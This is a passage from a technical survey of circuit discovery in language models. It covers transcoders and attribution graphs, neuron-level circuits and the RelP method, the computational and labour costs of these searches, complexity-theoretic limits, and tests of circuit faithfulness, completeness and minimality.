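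### Transcoders and the replacement model

Features from sparse autoencoders describe the activations before and after an MLP, but not the computation inside it. The effect of one feature on another through the MLP depends on everything else in the input. A transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features can replace the MLP's neurons.

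Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $\hat{y}^\ell$ for the predicted MLP output, it computes

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}.$$

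JumpReLU outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. The training loss is

$$\sum_\ell \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell, i} \tanh\!\big(c\, \lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^\ell \rVert\, a_i^\ell\big),$$

where $y^\ell$ is the real MLP output and $i$ runs over the features. Since tanh levels off, a very active feature costs little more than a moderately active one, and the penalty comes closer to counting the active features.

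Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. With the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model, which had 10 million features, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded the easiest cases by using only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement that disagrees with the original on half of these prompts is a poor basis for explaining it.

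Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add the transcoder's errors back in and freeze the attention weights and normalization divisors at their values for that prompt. The replacement model's output then matches the original model's exactly, but only because the added errors make up the difference, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

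### Drawing an attribution graph

Freezing these parts makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The weight of the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes from $s$ to $t$, through the residual stream and the frozen attention. The edges into a feature sum to its input before the JumpReLU threshold. An attribution graph contains these features, the input tokens, the possible outputs and the error nodes. The error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path back from the output stops when it reaches one.

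Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues measure each node's influence on the output along all paths. They take the absolute edge weights and rescale them so that the weights into each node add up to 1. The influence along a path is the product of its weights. If feature F supplies 0.7 of the input to the output node and feature G supplies 0.6 of the input to F, then G has an influence of 0.42 through F. With $A$ now standing for the table of rescaled weights, the total over all paths is

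$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

Removing nodes and edges with little influence typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

The last step is to group similar features by hand. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalization. Only the word's first letter matters for this completion, so the researchers merge the three features into one node. They tried clustering algorithms, but none produced all the groupings they needed. The grouping is a human interpretation of the graph, and a different question about the same prompt might need different groups.

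Because the attention patterns are frozen, an attribution graph shows what information the heads move, but not why they attend to one token rather than another. In the acronym example, the graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the output, but "National" has almost no influence. The researchers suspect that "National" mainly affects where the attention heads attend.

Cross-layer features can hide steps as well. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary transcoders, which are trained separately for each layer, contains a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapses this chain into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it leaves out how the Copenhagen and Denmark features seem to reinforce each other across layers.

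### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The best-known attribution graph comes from the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". It could produce this answer from a memorized link between the two cities, or through an intermediate step that identifies the state as Texas.

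The graph supports the second explanation. It contains groups of features for "Dallas", "state", "capital" and "Texas", and groups that promote capitals in general and "Austin" in particular. The main path runs from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin". Distributed alignment search would have required someone to propose "Texas" as a variable before the search, but this method did not.

To test such a path, the researchers change the activations of one group in the original model and check whether the later groups and the output respond as the graph predicts. Across many pairs of features, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence in the graph and the measured effect of ablating the earlier feature. In an experiment on 36 + 59, the predictions only partly held. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed Haiku's answer from 95 to 98, as if it had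 added 9 to 9 in the ones column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91.

The published examples are probably clearer than most. According to Knowledge Atlas, a site with reading notes on this research, the method yields a satisfying insight for about 25% of prompts and should be used for exploration, not for processing prompts in bulk.

Other groups have since taken up the method. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce a collection of replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic has also released an open-source library for making the graphs.

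### Looking at neurons in the right place

Researchers who build graphs from learned features assume that neurons are unsuitable as nodes. The 1,500 neurons needed for half of Pythia's performance seemed to confirm this, and Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder beat neurons on every measure they used. But Ameisen and colleagues chose the neurons by how active they were, and a very active neuron may have little effect on the output.

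Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons also used the wrong neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP computes

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\mathrm{up}}\,x, \qquad \text{output} = W_{\mathrm{down}}\,h,$$

where SiLU is a smooth function applied to each entry and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The vector $h$ has 14,336 entries, and the last step, called the down-projection, compresses it to 4,096. Marks and colleagues had used entries of the output as their neurons, while Arora and colleagues use entries of $h$.

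The difference matters because each entry of $h$ affects many entries of the output. Suppose a grammatical change raises one neuron's activation by 2, and the down-projection multiplies it by (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The four outputs change by 1, −1, 1 and 1. Representing this change takes four nodes in a circuit made of outputs but only one in a circuit made of neurons.

Arora and colleagues tested this on the same four kinds of subject-verb agreement, using 300 sentence pairs to find each circuit and 40 others to evaluate it. They measured faithfulness, which should be close to 1 for a good circuit, and completeness, which should be close to 0. Completeness is the share of the behaviour that remains after ablating only the circuit. At similar scores, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. The results were much the same for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

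The distribution of the scores supports the same conclusion. The highest-scoring MLP outputs were concentrated in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring neurons were spread more evenly through the network. The neurons' scores also included more extreme values, so a circuit can reach a given total effect with fewer neurons than MLP outputs.

### RelP

With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of features. To close this gap, Arora and colleagues used RelP, an attribution method that another team developed at the same time. RelP computes gradients through a simplified version of the network, in which the non-linear steps have become multiplications by constants:

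| Step | Original | What RelP freezes |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Divides the vector by its typical size | The divisor |
| SiLU | Multiplies each entry $a$ by $\mathrm{sigmoid}(a)$ | The sigmoid |
| Attention | Averages vectors from earlier tokens | The weights in the average |

The constants are the values these parts take on the current input, so the output stays the same and only the gradients change. If a neuron has activation $v$ on the original input and $v'$ on the alternative, its score is

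$$(v - v') \cdot \frac{\partial m_{\mathrm{frozen}}}{\partial v}.$$

Freezing helps where an ordinary gradient is misleading. For example, SiLU reaches its minimum of −0.28 at $a = -1.28$, so its slope there is 0, and multiplying the slope by the input gives a contribution of 0. RelP holds the sigmoid at 0.22 and treats the function as $0.22a$, which gives the correct contribution of −0.28.

The MLP needs one more correction because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on $x$. If the gate is $2.2x$, the other factor is $3x$ and the frozen sigmoid is 0.9, the neuron's activation at $x = 1$ is 0.9 × 2.2 × 3 = 5.94. The gradient is 11.88 because a small increase in $x$ raises both factors, so multiplying the gradient by the input counts the activation twice. RelP halves the gradient at each such multiplication. With this rule, and with zero as the alternative value, the contributions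 add up to the same total at every layer.

RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in these experiments. Its scores don't account for how a patch would change the attention weights, but this affects only which neurons it selects, because the researchers tested the finished circuits on the original network.

With RelP, about 200 neurons (counting a neuron once for each token position where it appears) reached almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. This was on a par with sparse autoencoder features for the MLP outputs, without the need to train a dictionary of features. RelP also slightly improved the circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, so part of the earlier gap between methods came from attribution rather than the choice of node.

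Neurons also gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs when Arora and colleagues computed the scores from single sentences instead of pairs, with zero as the alternative value. They still used pairs for evaluation because the output measure compared the right verb form with the wrong one.

These tests ablated only other MLP neurons and left the attention heads running, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism. RelP's advantage was also smaller for coarser nodes. On Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, which uses whole heads and MLPs, RelP's average error in Llama 3.1 was 0.08, the same as plain edge attribution patching and slightly lower than the 0.10 of the version with integrated gradients.

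### Is a sparse circuit readable?

A circuit of 200 neurons is small enough to inspect, but people may still not understand it. Arora and colleagues tested this on several tasks, starting with the Dallas question. They found 257 high-scoring neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using another team's automatically generated descriptions. They selected 23 neurons with particularly meaningful descriptions by hand and sorted them into six groups that matched those in Claude.

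They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the "state" group did not affect the top answer. For most of a set of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron from the "say a capital" group switched the answer from the capital to the state.

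This is good evidence that some neurons have clear roles and that the intermediate step through Texas is not an artefact of transcoders, but it is weaker evidence that the whole circuit is readable. The researchers chose the 23 neurons, about 9% of the circuit, because their descriptions made sense. They had also removed 12 neurons that were active on every dataset, and they already knew which six groups to look for.

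The addition task shows how misleading the descriptions can be. The researchers ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose contribution to the output depended on a digit of the answer. They found at least one such neuron for every possible last digit. The AUROC in this table is the probability that a neuron's score is higher for a random sum with the property than for one without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

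| Neuron contributes when | AUROC | Automatic description |
|---|---|---|
| The answer ends in 1 | 0.999 | The word "and" before lists |
| The answer ends in 7 | 0.990 | Years, in texts about US presidents or historical timelines |
| The tens digit is 6 | 0.882 | Historical context, notably Lyndon B. Johnson |

The last two descriptions contain a clue to the neurons' role in adding numbers, since the examples of years include ones ending in 7, and Johnson was president in the 1960s. But few people would infer that role from them. The researchers found it by sorting the sums by their digits, which means they had already guessed that digits mattered.

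The sign of an activation also makes neurons harder to interpret. In the agreement circuit, the highest-scoring neuron is positive on the English word "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. The researchers interpret this as a language-dependent neuron for singular nouns and third-person pronouns. Another neuron is negative on plural subjects such as "they", but the automatic description of its positive side is about the Portuguese word "podem".

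The edges are even harder to read. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and call for better ways to group and describe them. Their follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), automates the tracing from start to finish, and they report that it largely addresses these problems.

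The paper removes one reason for training a dictionary, since neurons can give circuits that are just as small and faithful. It doesn't show that a neuron is as easy to interpret as a learned feature. People rated features in Pythia as more interpretable than neurons, but the comparison included the kind of "neuron" that Arora and colleagues consider a poor baseline. Transcoder features also scored higher in Ameisen and colleagues' automated evaluation, but such scores are unreliable. A fairer test would have people explain the nodes of two equally small and faithful circuits, one made of neurons and one of features.

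### Training for sparse connections

Another option is to train a network that is easier to analyse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers with most of their weights held at zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. Every zero weight removes a possible edge before the search begins, which addresses the part of the problem that using small sets of neurons does not solve. The resulting circuits were smaller and easier to understand than those of ordinary transformers.

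Making the weights sparser also makes the model less capable, and the researcher has to train a new network, as in interchange intervention training. This approach suits questions about how a transformer could do a task, but it is less useful for explaining a model already in use.

Arora and colleagues suggest that ordinary models may be getting sparser. Gated MLPs like Llama's may represent more features without losing sparsity, and mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their MLPs. They offer this as a possible explanation of their results but don't test it. If it's right, neurons could become better nodes without anyone training models for interpretability.

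## Counting the cost in computation and labour

Using neurons as nodes avoids the cost of training a dictionary, but which kind of graph is cheaper overall depends on four separate costs:

| Cost | Example | When it comes up again |
|---|---|---|
| Running the network | One run for each patched edge | Every analysis |
| Training helper modules | Sparse autoencoders; rotations for distributed alignment search (DAS) | Autoencoders for every new model, rotations for every new variable and location |
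| Preparing data and hypotheses | Sentence pairs; a high-level causal model | Every new task |
| Labelling and reading nodes | Finding out what a head or feature does | Labels for every new set of features, reading for every graph |

### How often the network has to run

In their survey, Mueller and colleagues estimate how many runs each kind of search needs for one input. The table applies their formulas to GPT-2 small, which has $\ell = 12$ layers and activation vectors with $d = 768$ entries. It assumes a dictionary of $f = 131{,}072$ learned features per layer. A "neuron" is one entry of a layer's activation vector.

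| Search | Runs | In GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer, one at a time | $\ell$ | 12 |
| Every neuron, one at a time | $\ell d$ | 9,216 |
| Every possible set of neurons | $2^{\ell d}$ | A number with 2,775 digits |
| Every learned feature, one at a time | $\ell f$ | 1.6 million |
| All neurons or features, by gradient attribution | Constant | A few |
| One trained subspace per layer | $\ell$ | 12 |

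Attribution is the fastest method wherever it applies, but it gives only linear estimates. Mueller and colleagues advise against scoring a set of neurons by adding up their individual attributions, because neurons can interact, duplicate each other or combine non-linearly.

These counts leave out training, so they understate the computation some methods need. The 12 runs in the last row require training 12 rotations first or, for Boundless DAS, one for every layer and token position.

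### A budget for one task

Suppose a researcher wants to score every edge between GPT-2 small's heads and MLPs, using 200 input pairs. Conmy and colleagues put the number of edges at 32,000, and the exact count in Hanna and colleagues' version of the graph is 32,491. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), which also scores all the edges of GPT-2 small, similarly uses 200 prompts per task.

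We also assume that a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, and that one GPU runs 1,000 forward passes per second on short prompts.

| Method | Forward passes per pair | Backward passes per pair | Total cost in forward passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of every edge | 32,002 | 0 | 6,400,400 | 1 h 47 min |
| Plain attribution | 2 | 1 | 800 | 0.8 s |
| Attribution with five steps | 6 | 5 | 3,200 | 3 s |
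| Five steps, repeated for each part of each layer | 127 | 125 | 75,400 | 75 s |

The last row is the variant from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which blends the activations of one part of the network at a time instead of blending the inputs. Hanna and colleagues explain that this method has to repeat the steps for every group of nodes that the network computes in parallel. GPT-2 small has 25 such groups (the token vectors, 12 sets of attention heads and 12 MLPs), so the number is 125. In their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues describe the amount of computation as steps times layers, which would give 60 here, an underestimate.

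The extra steps don't seem to help much for edges between heads and MLPs. Hanna and colleagues found that the variant's circuits were about as faithful as those from the ordinary five-step method. Three steps would have been enough on the tasks where they compared step counts. Even averaging the gradients on just the original and alternative inputs did as well as five steps on five of six tasks.

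ACDC, which cuts one edge at a time, falls near the top row of the table. Syed and colleagues write that the number of passes it needs grows exponentially with the number of nodes. This looks like a mistake, because ACDC tests each edge at most once and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes.

Exact patching is therefore slow but feasible on GPT-2 small. It quickly becomes impractical on larger models, which have more edges to patch and take longer per run. CodeLlama-13B has 3.88 million edges and about 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. Assuming each run also takes 100 times as long, exact patching would take about two and a half years on one GPU. Plain attribution would take 80 seconds, provided the model fits in memory.

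The computation required can also make exact patching less accurate, because researchers save time by using fewer examples. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples in their benchmark, and could still run exact patching only on the two smallest models. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, its average error was 0.02, compared with 0.03 for five-step attribution. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the error was 0.49 for exact patching and 0.02 for five-step attribution. They suspect that using fewer examples caused the larger error, although testing each edge by itself is also a weakness of exact patching.

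### Training, labelling and reading

Mueller and colleagues say in their survey that training one sparse autoencoder can take over a day on an A100 GPU, even for a model with fewer than a billion parameters. At one day each (a low estimate), training 12 autoencoders takes 288 GPU-hours, about 160 times as long as exact patching of one task. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the training costs $576.

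If each dictionary has 131,072 features, there are about 1.5 million features to label. In July 2024, EleutherAI, a research group that develops labelling software, estimated that it would cost $1,300 to label that many GPT-2 features with Llama 3.1, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000.

Most of the saving came from cheaper tests of the labels. EleutherAI estimated that writing a million labels with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost $3,400. Scoring them by simulation would cost another $96,000, while detection, which judges whole excerpts, would cost only $2,540. The detection estimate covers five excerpts per feature, which is very few given how much scores vary with the choice of excerpts. Using 70 excerpts would cost about $36,000 if the cost rises in proportion to their number.

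Writing a million labels with Llama 3.1 cost $200 using a later version of the software, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024).

Reading one graph requires labels only for the features in it. At EleutherAI's Llama price, labelling a graph of 100 features costs about nine cents. If a person takes three minutes to check each label (an assumption), checking the graph's labels takes five hours. Checking all 1.5 million labels in the collection would take 75,000 hours, or about 37 working years.

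Boundless DAS needs no labels, but it needs more training runs. This estimate assumes prompts of 15 tokens and training runs that each go through 10,000 pairs three times. GPT-2 small then has 12 × 15 = 180 combinations of layer and token, with one run for each. Every pair requires a forward pass on the source, plus a forward and a backward pass on the base, which together take as much computation as four forward passes. One run therefore takes two minutes, and all 180 take six hours.

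The search has to start again for each new variable. For most tasks in their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues shortened the search by choosing a few token positions by hand. With two positions instead of 15, it would take 48 minutes, but someone has to know the task well enough to choose the right ones.

These searches cost very little on a model of this size. At $2 per GPU-hour, exact patching costs less than $4 and the full DAS search costs $12. Assuming a researcher's time costs $50 per hour, one eight-hour day of writing sentence pairs or testing what a head does costs as much as 200 GPU-hours. So for GPT-2 small, a search that reduces the work before and after it is much more useful than a faster one. For a model 100 times the size, computation may well be the larger cost.

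### Sharing the one-time costs

Feature dictionaries are expensive to make but cheap to reuse. If a dictionary and its labels cost $F$ once, and a study costs $b$ without them and $a$ with them, they pay for themselves after

$$n = \frac{F}{b - a}$$

studies.

Suppose the one-time cost includes $576 for training and $2,000 for 40 hours of a researcher's setup time. Suppose also that readable features save 30 hours of interpretation per study, worth $1,500. The 40 hours and the 30 hours are both assumptions. The last column shows the result if the saving is only five hours per study.

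| Labels | One-time cost | Studies to break even, saving 30 hours each | Saving 5 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only for the nodes in each graph | $2,576 | 2 | 11 |
| All features, with Llama 3.1 | $3,876 | 3 | 16 |
| All features, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $11,076 | 8 | 45 |
| All features, with earlier methods | About $202,600 | About 135 | About 810 |

The number of hours saved matters more than the amount of computation used, and it is also the least certain figure. If the features are no easier to interpret than neurons, the dictionary won't save enough labour to justify the computation.

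Researchers studying a popular model can often skip the one-time work. Neuronpedia, the public directory of features, lists dictionaries for GPT-2 small from OpenAI, Apollo Research and others. This matters more for larger models. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes a dictionary of 16 million features trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. Just running the model on that much text takes about as much compute as running 800,000 of the five-step searches in the budget above on GPT-4 with 15-token prompts.

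Sharing stops working when fine-tuning, pruning or editing changes the model too much for the dictionary to fit. Merging two models can have the same effect. *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging* (2024) identifies which features of a model trained on Lua code survive a merger. A laboratory that replaces its model every month would therefore have to reach the break-even number within a month, or show that the old dictionary still works. Checking that the dictionary reconstructs the new activations well is a sensible start, but a feature could keep its direction and still change roles.

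A dictionary can also be a poor fit for new text, even if the model stays the same. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through a 131,000-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, in excerpts of 256 tokens. On average, 15% of a layer's features were never active. With excerpts of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, the share fell to 5%. With text closer to the training data, it was only 1%, even in the short excerpts. Someone who studies short prompts from a specialized field may therefore be devoting resources to many features that never activate.

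Input pairs are easier to share between models because they depend mainly on the task. Mueller and colleagues released 40,000 examples of indirect object identification and about 75,000 of arithmetic with their benchmark, each with fixed alternative inputs. They still had to choose names that are a single token in every model, and they left Gemma and Qwen out of the arithmetic circuits because those models split numbers into digits.

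### What complexity theory says

Attribution is fast because it scores edges individually. Finding the smallest set of nodes that performs a task means searching over combinations of nodes. The known circuit for indirect object identification has 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and there are about $3 \times 10^{28}$ ways to choose 26 heads. Testing them all on one prompt, at 1,000 per second, would take about $10^{18}$ years.

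A more efficient algorithm might avoid most of these tests. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) works out when this is possible for multi-layer perceptrons. It calls a problem tractable if some algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP-hard problems have no such algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely.

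| Question | Worst case |
|---|---|
| Which neurons are active on one set of inputs and inactive on another? | Polynomial time |
| Which circuit gives the network's output on this input and contains at least one neuron it can't lose? | Polynomial time |
| Is there a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the network's output on this input? | NP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most $u$ neurons whose removal changes the output on this input? | NP-complete |
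| Is there a set of at most $k$ neurons that produces another input's output when patched? | NP-complete |
| Is there a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the network's output on every possible input? | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, probably harder still |

NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, the class of problems whose proposed answers are quick to check. For example, one can check a proposed circuit for the third row by running it once. Checking a circuit for the last row would mean testing every possible input, so a circuit can pass on a whole dataset and still fail on other inputs.

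Hard problems sometimes become manageable if one quantity, $k$, stays small. For a network with $n$ neurons, an algorithm might need about $2^k n$ steps or about $n^k$. With $n = 36{,}864$ and $k = 10$, the first is about 38 million and the second about $5 \times 10^{45}$. Adolfi and colleagues found that an algorithm of the first kind is unlikely to exist for finding small circuits, even if the network is shallow and the circuit has few neurons. They also ruled out several kinds of approximation, such as always finding a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one's size.

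Checking whether a behaviour survives removing any subset of a given set of neurons is hard in general, but manageable if the set is small. This is encouraging for work on backups, since the equivalent check on GPT-2 small's three name-mover heads and eight backups takes at most $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ ablations.

### What this means for practical searches

ACDC and attribution both run in polynomial time, so neither can be expected to find the smallest circuit in every network. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is better suited to finding what they call a quasi-minimal circuit, the problem in the second row.

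That problem is easy because the circuit only has to preserve the output and contain one neuron it can't lose. One can find such a circuit by removing neurons one by one, in any order, until the output changes, then restoring the last neuron removed. If removing every neuron changes the output, repeatedly halving the list finds such a point among 36,864 neurons in about 16 runs. But the circuit may contain thousands of neurons that do nothing. ACDC usually does much better because it tries every edge, but it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest circuit.

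Adolfi and colleagues prove that it is hard to find a circuit from which nothing more can be removed when the circuit's size is also limited. They leave open whether it is hard without that limit. This matters for ACDC because a researcher who runs it sets a threshold for the damage rather than a maximum number of edges.

The NP-complete problems in the table can be translated efficiently into satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. Existing programs solve many large satisfiability problems, even though the worst cases are intractable, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest using the same techniques here. No efficient translation into satisfiability is known for the last problem in the table.

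These results don't show that circuits are hard to find in a typical trained network. A worst-case result means only that every fast algorithm fails on some networks, and those networks may look nothing like a language model. Training might produce redundancy or another structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, since existing searches often give unfaithful or inconsistent circuits. That evidence seems fairly weak, because poor attribution scores or badly chosen input pairs would cause the same problems.

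The proofs also require a circuit to match the network's output exactly, which is a stricter standard than most researchers use. A researcher may accept a faithfulness of 0.9, and Adolfi and colleagues list approximate outputs as a subject for future work. Their results apply to searches among the neurons of a transformer, because transformers contain MLPs, but don't directly cover graphs whose nodes are whole attention heads. Complexity theory describes how computation grows with size, so researchers can't use it to predict how many hours a search of a particular model will take.

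## Testing the finished graph

A search returns a circuit even if the network has no compact mechanism, so researchers need to test the circuit on data they didn't use to find it. For a high-level causal model, they need to run interchange interventions on new pairs of inputs and apply the controls for over-flexible matching described earlier. Researchers developed the tests below mainly for circuits.

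### Faithfulness, then completeness

The first test is faithfulness on held-out examples. The result depends on how much of the network keeps its normal values. An edge-level test keeps them only on the circuit's own edges, while a source-level test keeps them on every outgoing edge of any component with at least one edge in the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that circuits were up to 85 percentage points more accurate in source-level tests. If the edges are part of the explanation, the circuit has to pass the edge-level test.

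The next test is completeness: remove the circuit and check that the behaviour disappears. Chen and colleagues use a toy network to show why faithfulness isn't enough. Four nodes feed the output $C$:

$$B_1 = A_1 \text{ and } A_2, \qquad B_2 = A_3 \text{ or } A_4, \qquad C = B_1 + B_2$$

Suppose each of the four nodes has the value 1 on the original input, and ablating a node sets it to 0. The whole network then outputs 2, and the fully ablated network outputs 0.

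| Circuit | Output of the circuit alone | Output with the circuit removed |
|---|---|---|
| $A_1, A_2, A_3, A_4$ | 2 | 0 |
| $A_1, A_2, A_3$ | 2 | 1 |
| $A_1, A_3, A_4$ | 1 | 0 |

The second circuit has a perfect faithfulness of 1, but half of the behaviour remains when the circuit is removed because $A_4$ does the same job as $A_3$. The third circuit is complete but has a faithfulness of only 0.5.

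Wang and colleagues originally proposed a stricter version of the completeness test. The researcher removes each possible set of the circuit's nodes from both the circuit and the network, and checks that the two still behave alike. Removing $A_3$ exposes the second circuit, since the network still outputs 2 while the circuit outputs 1. But a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such sets, so researchers can only sample them, and many remove the whole circuit instead.

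A circuit can easily pass that simpler test while leaving out most of the mechanism. If it includes a component the network needs for almost everything, removing the circuit will destroy the behaviour. Completeness therefore means little unless the circuit is also faithful and small.

### Minimality

The usual minimality test removes one node at a time and checks that each removal does damage. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that a circuit can pass this test and still contain unnecessary nodes. Their toy network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and combines six nodes with XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

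- $v_1 = x_2$
- $v_2$ and $v_3$ both equal $x_1$
- $v_4$ and $v_5$ both equal $x_1$ XOR $x_2$
- $v_6 = 0$

The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs $x_2$. Hadad and colleagues define four standards of minimality, from weakest to strongest:

| Standard | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one node is essential | $v_1$ to $v_5$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks the circuit | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
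| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of nodes breaks the circuit | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit is smaller | $v_1$ |

The circuit $v_1, v_2, v_3$ passes the usual test, even though removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves the circuit faithful. Removing nodes greedily, one after another, guarantees a subset-minimal circuit if adding nodes to a faithful circuit can never make it unfaithful. Language models often violate this condition because they contain components that work against the right answer.

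### Random circuits and new inputs

A circuit may also be faithful mainly because it is large, so it should be more faithful than random circuits of the same size. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test, in which the number of random circuits that beat the candidate follows a binomial distribution. For example, beating 29 out of 29 random circuits is enough to show that a circuit is better than 90% of all such circuits, because a circuit that wasn't would do this less than 5% of the time.

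Beating random circuits is an easy test to pass. Each of the 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* beat 100 random ones, but the random circuits were made of edges chosen without regard to whether they connected.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how a random control can mislead. Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected MLP neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. On new questions, zeroing the selected neurons reduced the lead by 24%. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. The model needs these neurons for the task, but there is no sign that they carry information about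 any particular capital. Testing for that requires patching from inputs with different content.

The last test uses new kinds of input. Held-out examples often share a template with the ones used in the search, so they can't show whether the circuit works on other wordings. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites earlier work in which the well-studied circuit for indirect object identification failed systematically on some ordinary inputs.

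How far a circuit should generalize depends on what it is meant to explain. In another of Yavuz's experiments, groups of neurons selected for one two-step question kept their effect when that question was rephrased, but had much less effect on other two-step questions. Such limited generalization is fine for an explanation of one answer, but not for an explanation of two-step reasoning in general.

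### When faithfulness favours the worse circuit

Researchers often use faithfulness to choose between circuits as well as to test a finished one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how often this leads to the wrong choice. They used four tasks with published circuits: indirect object identification, greater-than, completing Python documentation, and acronyms. They ran each of four search methods 30 times per task, setting the circuit size to match the published one. They then compared every pair of distinct circuits that the same method found for the same task.

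Each circuit received two scores. The first was faithfulness on 100 prompts, measured by KL divergence. The second was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the network, including the network's mistakes, on 100 different prompts. For the greater-than task, the second score was based on valid answers instead. The "worse" circuit in a pair is the one with the lower second score.

| Search method | Pairs where faithfulness favoured the worse circuit | Average loss in those pairs |
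|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP (a learned edge mask) | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

The losses are in percentage points, so a loss of one point means a different answer on one prompt in a hundred. The differences are small enough that some of the reversals could come from using different prompts for the two scores.

The scores also measure different things. Suppose the network gives "Mary" a probability of 0.52 and "John" 0.48. A circuit that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 has the wrong answer, even though its KL divergence from the network is only 0.002. The divergence is 0.47 for a second circuit that gives them 0.90 and 0.10, which has the right answer. It isn't obvious that the second circuit is the better explanation.

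Larger errors are rare. Geng and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other measures of faithfulness and two other kinds of ablation. In fewer than 1% of these comparisons, all three measures favoured a circuit that was worse by at least five points.

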